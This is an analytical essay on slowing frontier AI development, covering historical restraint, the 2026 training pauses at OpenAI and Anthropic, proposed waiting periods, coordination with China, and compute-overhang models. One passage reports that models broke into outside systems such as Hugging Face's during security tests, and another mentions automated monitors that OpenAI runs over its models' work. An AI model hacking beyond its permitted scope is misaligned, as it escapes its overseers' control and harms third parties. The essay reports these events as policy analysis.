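*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, argues against the idea that technology follows an inevitable path. Grace listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that had advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified foods, recombinant DNA, fracking, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, for which US regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

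Heninger then completed three in-depth studies for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looked for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over harms to others. Researchers picked promising cases from candidates they found by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. Heninger's studies covered nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. He estimates that moving a fifth of US electricity from coal to nuclear power under better rules would save $16 billion a year in direct costs, and thousands to tens of thousands of lives. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists modified crops only among the cases that nobody at the group has investigated.

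Because the researchers went looking for restraint, their cases can prove that it happens but can't show how often. The list of about 160 candidate cases by Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has the same limitation. On the other hand, a technology that nobody built leaves few records, so historians may miss many more cases. Rick Korzekwa, summing up the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says his biggest doubt is whether any company or official could have collected the huge benefits to society. If not, the temptation may have been much smaller than the totals suggest.

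Heninger's more systematic overhang study examined whether other technologies catch up quickly after a pause, as the idea of a compute overhang predicts for AI. He searched several hundred graphs of technical progress from two databases for steady growth, a halt with an outside cause, and then a burst of faster growth back to the old trend. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed, such as alcohol in the United States.

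The nearest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. During that period, the Second World War diverted industry to other work but sped up the development of jet engines. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly for two years, without quite regaining the old trend. Fiber-optic cables followed the pattern of a halt and rapid catch-up more closely, but a technical difficulty caused the halt. Heninger concluded that he knew of no good example.

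His explanations are more useful than the tally. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and students gradually leave while it lasts, and makers of the main input may slow down if they lose a big customer. That last risk is greater for AI, which is one of the main markets for its chips, than for racing cars, which buy hardly any of the world's jet engines. But if bans seldom end completely, history has hardly tested overhang, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that AI would not catch up after a ban.

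### What carries over to AI

| | Who could profit | Producers | Visibility | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Utilities, when demand was growing | A few reactor makers, many utilities | Very high | France and later China built on |
| Supersonic airliners | Almost nobody | Three projects worldwide | Very high | Europe went first and lost money |
| Recombinant DNA | Unclear in 1974, large soon after | Scattered laboratories | Low | Largely paused as well |
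| Modified crops | Seed companies and farmers | A handful of seed companies | Moderate, since tests can identify seeds | The Americas pulled ahead |
| Frontier AI | AI companies | A handful of companies | High for data centers, low for what they compute | Some are only months behind |

People who expect politics to slow AI for years can point to nuclear power. Like nuclear plants, frontier AI needs enormous sites and patient investors. It also needs a lot of electricity, and regulators would have only a few companies to watch. Korzekwa thinks the nuclear lessons carry over best if powerful AI keeps needing large facilities and equipment that governments can track. He adds that officials are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they can turn down benefits worth billions. Germany's response to Fukushima shows that the public reaction can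 be far out of proportion to the harm, and can follow an accident in another country. Limits on use also hold back the technology. Utilities that built fewer reactors learned less about building them cheaply.

AI may be harder to slow than nuclear power, partly because its makers can profit more directly and sooner. Much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which utilities couldn't charge for. In the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one commenter argues that a company can train and release an AI within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes strict rules harder to pass. Rules on AI are also harder to enforce. Korzekwa notes that a reactor under construction is unmistakable, but a data center training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

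The larger difference is that, as Korzekwa observes, two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, while a single powerful AI might be enough to do global harm. If a rule stops nine out of ten builders, the country gets about a tenth of the reactors. The same rule applied to AI companies would delay the first advanced AI only by however far the remaining company was behind the leader. The American slowdown in building reactors came more than two decades after the first ones had started up, so it limited how many people used a technology that already existed.

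American reactor rules tightened over a decade or more before new permits stopped. Governments may have far less time with AI. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their expected date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Restraint can come quickly, as it did when Berg's committee acted within about a year of the first gene-splicing experiments in bacteria, but the committee only had to persuade a small group of scientists who had little money at stake.

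Recombinant DNA and modified crops are therefore the closer precedents for when a company first reaches the Automated Coder milestone, and they suggest a delay of months or a change in who leads. Nuclear power is the better guide to when AI does most paid work, and individual countries could fall decades behind. Supersonic passenger flight, unlike these technologies, stopped worldwide once governments and airlines decided it would never be profitable. If investors came to the same view of AI, they could slow it in every country at once, much as funders did when they cut AI research in the 1970s and 1980s.

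## The company training pauses of 2026 and the prospects for a coordinated one

Berg's 1974 letter persuaded biologists in many countries to put off experiments, but the nearest equivalent in AI did not persuade any company to pause. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and all the main developers to take part, and they asked governments to impose a pause if companies did not act quickly.

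OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. By May Google was training its own rival to GPT-4, which it unveiled in December. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company in July. A six-month pause would have delayed OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI, so those competitors had little reason to join one.

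Amodei, whose company did not pause in 2023 either, wrote in September 2026 that pausing then had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He likened studying the dangers of advanced AI on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The argument suits a company that was behind in 2023 and is now at or near the front, but it is reasonable, because a pause is more useful when researchers have something to study.

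### Two stops at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. In OpenAI's case, the systems belonged to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra, and would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that threshold. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week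 pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The pause was limited in scope. OpenAI did not mention halting pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Many other research jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but did not quantify either.

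The automated monitors that OpenAI now runs over its models' work will be a lasting demand on its computing. OpenAI estimates that they use about 20 percent as much computing as the activity they watch. If that overhead applied to all of a company's compute, and its compute grew fivefold a year, about six weeks of growth would make up for it. OpenAI monitors only part of its work this way, so the real setback should be smaller.

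Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a report in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Customers were using Astra by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI said it would slow the model down.

Around that date, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of compute loses less by pausing research, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve paying customers.

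OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models in September. On October 23 it announced that it had resumed, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If training resumed around then, the halt lasted between three and seven weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put OpenAI's slowdown that autumn at about six weeks.

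### Anthropic's proposals and its delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the same week as the reports of Altman's offer. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those in the July incident but were more capable could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

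Amodei proposed that each frontier company first give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks do with resident government supervisors. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with evaluators.

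On November 30 he turned the plan into an outline for legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

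Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had held back general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and restricted its own staff's use of one of them pending more tests.

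Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. It can also keep improving its already pretrained models. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that if such a public pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it.

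The staff transfers are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the postponed start date. No outsider knew when the company had planned to begin pretraining, so it could announce a postponement without giving anything up, whereas moving a hundred engineers off a project meant losing their work on it. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public in November at $83, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

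### How much a waiting period would slow research

Amodei's proposed law would include a "speed limit", a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) defines as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier.

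Time horizons give a rough idea of what these waits would do. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and companies keep producing new models, a wait would leave AI research always using a model that is out of date by the length of the wait. The nine-month wait in the table comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Wait | Where it comes from | Time horizon of the AI allowed in research, compared with the newest |
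|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's experiment | 92% |
| 60 days | Low end of Amodei's proposed law | 68% |
| 90 days | High end of Amodei's proposed law | 57% |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project option | 18% |

The figure for nine months exaggerates the gap, because new models arrive in jumps and a long wait would itself slow the doubling. The 14-day wait would hardly matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If so, a company that used no AI in its research for those two weeks would lose less than six days per model, and Anthropic's promise is much less strict than that.

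Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and at first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 was closer. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would reach a dangerous level six model generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. The waits would then delay AI by 84 days even if all progress stopped during each one, and by about five weeks at today's estimated speedup.

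He is right that 14 days does little by itself, but it gives Anthropic and its evaluators a chance to work out how to enforce such a rule, which they would need to know before anyone extended it to 60 days or nine months. The AI Futures Project's other option, limits on the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable, would restrict companies much more from the first day.

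### OpenAI's ceiling

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people and requiring companies to prove their safeguards are good enough before passing each new threshold of ability. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up humanity's control of its future, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

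The ceiling would come too late to affect most timelines, because it limits how far AI may surpass people. It would not delay an AI that only matches them, such as one that reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The thresholds could delay such an AI, depending on where companies set them.

OpenAI mentions measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text (lower is better). A model can become much better at long tasks through reinforcement learning without becoming better at predicting text, so a ceiling based on perplexity might miss a good deal of progress. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because the requirement to prove safeguards would be a real restriction if somebody other than the company judged the proof.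 Altman and Brockman were writing about shared standards, though, which other companies would have to accept.

### Objections to the pauses

Many critics doubt the companies' motives. Some of the Chinese internet users quoted by Liu wondered what evidence would let outsiders confirm that OpenAI's systems had become safer. Others suspected marketing, or asked whether companies would routinely use safety pauses to excuse disappointing training runs. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see Anthropic's concern with safety as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position.

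Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were unhappy that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. A company under that pressure has good reason not to stop training without cause, but also good reason to describe a run that went badly as an act of caution. Without evaluators inside the company, outsiders can't tell a cautious pause from a failed run, which is the best argument for having them.

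Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies are not slowing down nearly enough. Amodei's strategy is to lead the industry so that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, but Mowshowitz replies that they also copy its speed. He considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so he doesn't think rivals copying it makes up for their added speed. Amodei concedes that rivals copy Anthropic's speed, and that a company in second place can still influence its rivals' practices, though less strongly.

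Other people think that slowing AI does harm. The best support for their case comes from Amodei himself, who expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-week delay in its arrival would mean about 700,000 more deaths, which is a lot for a precaution with no proven benefit.

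By the same sum, with about 8 billion people alive, a six-week delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Someone who puts that chance at a few percent could easily believe that six weeks of security and alignment work would do this, but someone who puts it at one in a million can't, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction needed. The disagreement is mostly over the size of the danger, and the lives lost to delay change few minds.

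The remaining objection is that slowing down is futile because someone else will build the same thing. Amodei accepts a version of this, and rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. How much time that advantage gives the United States, and whether it would survive a slowdown, depends largely on chips.

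### Could the companies stop together?

Altman and Amodei both say they want rivals to slow down with them, and each has stopped some of his own company's training. That is far more support than the 2023 letter had. But they stopped at different times, and Amodei wants a law that controls how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman want to control how far it goes.

American antitrust law discourages the most direct solution, a private agreement. Competing companies may not agree to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models could look like such an agreement. On September 18, less than two weeks after Altman's and Amodei's proposals became public, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,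 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. US courts have long held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough, and these companies did not even slow down at the same time. But even a weak suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

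A law limiting the pace of AI development would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and competitors may lobby for one together. It would also bind companies that would never slow down voluntarily. But Congress would have to pass it and the president sign it, which is likely to take longer than any pause so far has lasted.

Coordinating a slowdown with China would be harder still. Fudan University's analysts conclude that both the United States and China would have to take part, because slowing down would work only if well-funded laboratories in different countries did so under the same conditions. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails"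 but didn't describe any. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government put that in a written statement, according to Voice of America. None of this commits either country to train its models more slowly.

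Any agreement would also need checking, and some promises are much easier to check than others. A very large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so an inspector with access to the data center could probably notice it. A waiting period restricts what a company's researchers do with a model it already has, and only someone working among them could see whether they comply. Even invited evaluators can't publish everything, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. China and the United States would each have to allow foreign evaluators into their best laboratories at a time when both worry about theft.

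The only long-range estimate in the forecasts discussed so far is of little help here. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation delays AI past 2043 at 30 percent, or under 2 percent a year if the risk is constant, but they did so before any frontier company had paused. Three pauses at two companies in four months suggest that another short pause by a single company is likely within a year. A simultaneous halt of a month or more by all the leading American companies before the end of 2027 looks unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten, because it would require either a legal route or a shock much worse than July's. A legally required waiting period is more plausible because it would demand less of everyone. These are rough guesses, and another serious incident would raise all of these probabilities.

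How long a joint pause could last would depend on who didn't join. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only some American companies paused, they would therefore start to lose their place within a few months. A pause by all of them would be hard to sustain for much longer than their lead over China. A longer pause would need China's agreement and checks that both governments trusted.

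### What the pauses have cost in months

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What kept going |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI, September to October | Training of its most advanced models | About 3 to 7 weeks | Training at other companies |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Smaller-scale research and work on existing models |

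Each company can have lost at most about the length of its pause, apart from side effects such as the time engineers spent rebuilding OpenAI's research systems. If OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run stayed on hold from mid-August until training resumed in late October, that run started more than nine weeks late, but the company trained and released other models in the meantime.

The pauses have probably delayed the world's frontier less than they delayed either company. Anthropic kept training while OpenAI stopped, and OpenAI had resumed before Anthropic's delay took effect. If Anthropic led throughout, OpenAI's two stops did not delay the frontier at all, and Anthropic's has delayed it by at most about six weeks so far, minus any time the smaller-scale research recovers. If both companies had stopped during the same six weeks, neither would have lost more time than it did, but the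 frontier would have been delayed by nearly the full six weeks unless Google or another rival was close behind.

With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a full six-week loss would leave the most capable AI on a given date with a time horizon about 23 percent shorter than it would otherwise have had. The delay can't affect milestones reached before the delayed model is ready. The AI Futures Project's forecast now puts the median date for a superhuman AI researcher at February 2027, and a model whose pretraining starts in January would almost certainly not be ready by then. If that forecast is right, a model that was already in training before Anthropic's delay will reach the milestone first.

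## What happens to progress after a pause ends

Anthropic keeps receiving chips while it holds back pretraining of its next model, so it should recover some of the lost time once it starts in January. Some opponents of pauses argue that AI would quickly catch up to where it would have been without one, leaving people less time to adjust. Their argument depends on compute overhang, the unused compute that builds up while companies hold back training.

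AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In the first, progress depends only on the chips and methods available, so a company catches up to where it would have been as soon as it is allowed to train again, and the pause causes no lasting delay. In the second, the company resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the full length of the pause. The actual outcome is probably between the two and depends on what continues during the pause.

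A company can catch up fully after a pause only if chips keep accumulating and methods for using them keep improving while the pause lasts. A ban on very large training runs allows both. Under a ban on all AI research, chips could still accumulate but methods would stop improving, and if chipmakers also stopped delivering, the company would restart where it left off. The pause also has to end abruptly. If a government raises a cap on training in small steps, companies can't use the accumulated chips all at once, and if it never lifts the cap, the overhang has no effect.

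### Catching up with more chips

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives a way to calculate how much time the extra chips alone would recover. The model covers the period from when a company reaches the Automated Coder milestone to when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed.

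In the model, compute doubles every six months, whatever the company does with it. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute that researchers use, so they need four times the compute to work twice as fast. Research speed therefore doubles every 12 months from compute alone. Help from better AI also makes researchers ten times as fast by the end of the path. Gan assumed the square root rather than estimating it, but it agrees with Parrack's rough figure that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

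Suppose the company normally spends half its compute on making AI more capable, and that it starts a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so one eighth of the new total is as much as half of the old one. The same holds at every later stage, because compute keeps doubling at the same rate. At each stage the late company has the same research compute and the same AI as it would have had a year earlier. It therefore reaches every milestone exactly a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Gan calls this the replay identity. If *K*(*t*) is compute in month *t*, *d* is how many months late the company starts and *u* is the number of months since it started, then

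½ × 2^(−*d*/6) × *K*(*d* + *u*) = ½ × *K*(*u*)

Gan would like the company to use the rest of its compute for safety research. In one of Gan's plans, the company does only safety research for 7.5 months. It then follows the old path with 21 percent of its compute and uses 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. This cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but nobody has measured how productive it is. The 75 percent is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. Customers would lose about half the value of the company's services over the first two years, so few companies would choose this plan voluntarily.

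A company with rivals would more likely keep spending half its compute on research and go faster than before. The time it would recover can be calculated from Gan's equations. The help that researchers get from AI depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date, so each milestone takes a fixed amount of research effort, not counting that help, whenever the company does the work. If one unit is the effort that the starting compute supports in a month, the company does about 31.7 units in 18 months at full speed, including 7.2 in the first six months and 14.3 in the last six.

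If the company pauses for the first six months, it is 7.2 units short at month 18. By then its compute supports 2.8 units a month and rising, so it makes up the shortfall in about 2.4 months. If it pauses at month 12 instead, research was already running twice as fast when it stopped. It misses 14.3 units and finishes about 4.4 months late. For a pause of *p* months starting in month *s*, the delay at the end of the path is

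12 × log₂(1 + (2^(*p*/12) − 1) ÷ 2^((18 − *s*)/12)) months

If compute also stands still, the company restarts with exactly the chips it had and finishes the full six months late.

The company makes up lost time gradually. After a six-month pause at the start, it reaches the next level of ability six months late, and the one originally due at month 12 about 3.3 months late. With longer pauses, it recovers a slightly smaller share of the lost time. A year's pause at the start delays the end by 5.2 months, while a pause of six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, would delay it by about 15 days. These figures assume that all work on making AI more capable stops, but at Anthropic some of that work has continued.

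After a pause, a company may also catch up more slowly than estimated because it has lost practice. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A company that has just received its chips may waste many of them on its first attempt.

### Better methods found during the pause

Gan's model leaves out any benefit the company would get from methods that researchers discover while it waits. Even under the AI Futures Project's strictest pause, engineers could make models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data. A looser pause that only capped compute would allow a lot of ordinary research.

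*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it takes to develop algorithmic improvements. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he used the original publication to add up the compute its experiments took and note how much hardware the researchers had. He then counted how many of the improvements could have been developed under various compute caps.

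About half of the 36 improvements would have fit under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have fit under a cap of eight H100s, a type of AI chip that frontier companies buy by the tens of thousands. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind most of today's language models, used a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. Nine of the improvements took almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. But some of these nine needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of a large model across many machines, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

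Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That may have been true of a GPT-2-sized cap, but his data suggest it is becoming less true. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical new method in 2028 would need roughly 1,000 H100s.

The study has other limits, and most of them make it underestimate the compute needed to find new methods. Published experiments leave out earlier failures, and often the later, larger tests that convinced a company to risk an expensive training run on the new method. Epoch AI warns that some methods work mainly at large scale, so a researcher with eight chips might find such a method without being able to tell that it was valuable. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully,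 so a method found with a lot of compute may not have needed it. Barnett also left out leading companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

He also counted methods without weighing how much each one saves. A rough calculation can still show how large the overhang could be. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. If chips grow fivefold during a one-year pause and methods improve as usual, the company restarts with 15 times its old effective compute. If the pause halves the improvement in methods (measured in doublings), the company restarts with about 8.7 times, and if the pause stops that improvement entirely, with five times. Most of the overhang in this example comes from the chips, so a pause that restricts experiments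 but not chip purchases would still leave a large overhang.

### How growing compute weakens an agreement

The same accumulation of chips makes a joint pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's, which at first accounts for about 81 percent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan set the model's numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, so the result isn't independent of that estimate.

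In that scenario, a leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Restricting the follower's hardware, or better protecting the leader's methods, extends this to between 13.4 and 15.2 months.

If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly restarts a year into the pause has four times the compute it had when the pause began, so its research runs twice as fast. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond.

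| Months into the joint pause when the follower secretly restarts | Months to catch up, if the follower has much less compute and learns from the leader | Months to catch up, if it has equal compute and relies on its own research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

Gan then works out how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. As the time to respond shrinks, they need more monitoring to discourage cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the leader has just under seven months to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never sign. In the example, a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret program in time is enough to deter one, because a country that is caught loses most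 of what it hoped to gain.

Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, as long as both countries keep buying chips. A shrinking response time is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China deal that would hold back frontier AI for years.

Even a leader that loses its place can recover quickly. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower passes it after a year. But the leader restarts with 64 times its original compute, completes the 18-month path in 3.6 months and still finishes before the follower. The three-year pause delays the finish by less than two years, and nearly all the progress happens in those 3.6 months.

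The research group Forethought thinks the danger is larger than that. Its paper *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) uses "dry tinder" to mean both the chips and the methods that would pile up during a pause. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. Meanwhile, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

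Forethought calculates that progress would be about 25 times faster if a pause broke down in 2033 and 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. This uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. A year of rapid AI self-improvement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Nobody has tested either rule over anything like a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and some steps, such as training a model, may not speed up that much. But both rules imply that progress would be much more abrupt after a long pause that ended suddenly than with no pause.

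Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. That would remove most of the overhang, but leaking better software to a secret project is easier than hiding a data center. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's data centers in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would give that order, since retaliation would wreck much of its own economy. According to *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, people planning a slowdown by companies have not settled whether to pace chip purchases as well.

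### Whether the chips would keep coming

All of these calculations assume that companies buy chips at the same rate during a pause. The best reply to the overhang argument is that they might buy more slowly. AI Impacts notes that better AI brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, so a company that stops improving its models during a pause may have trouble raising money for the next data center.

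How soon that would matter depends on how far ahead companies order. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building the largest data centers takes two to five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Companies would therefore have planned for most of the chips that arrive during a six-month pause long before the pause began. If the pause led them to cut their orders, the shortage would come after training had resumed. They could also cancel some existing orders, which would bring the shortage sooner, but a company as short of compute as OpenAI was in September would have little reason to.

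The effect on the timeline can be large. The table extends the earlier example, a six-month pause on an 18-month path, to cases where chip purchases slow down.

| What happens to compute | Delay if the pause comes at the start | Delay if it comes at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months throughout | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Doubles every 12 months during the pause, then every 6 | 4.1 months | 5.2 months |
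| Stands still during the pause, then doubles every 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Stands still during the pause, then doubles every 12 months | 10.5 months | 6.5 months |

In the last case, the delay is longer than the pause because investors have become permanently more cautious. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to have this effect. One of several years probably would, unless governments or customers kept paying for chips. If investors did become more cautious, much less compute would pile up than Forethought fears.

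### Evidence that would settle it

The pauses of 2026 are too short to show which of these cases is realistic. If companies catch up fully after a pause, their models' time horizons should return to the old trend line. If they don't catch up at all, the horizons should follow a parallel line, later by the length of the pause. After a six-week pause, horizons on the later line would be only about 23 percent shorter than on the old one, and individual models probably vary around the trend by more than that. After a six-month pause, they would be less than a third as long, a difference that would be easy to see.

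Another test is whether a company can jump to a much larger training run than it has ever done. AI Impacts asks how much weaker a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. Companies that enter the field late offer a partial answer. xAI, founded in 2023, had a model close to the frontier by early 2025. But xAI could hire people and copy methods from companies that had never stopped, and no such companies would exist after an industry-wide pause. Older technologies don't help much either, since AI Impacts found that overhang was uncommon among them and few had anything comparable to training compute.

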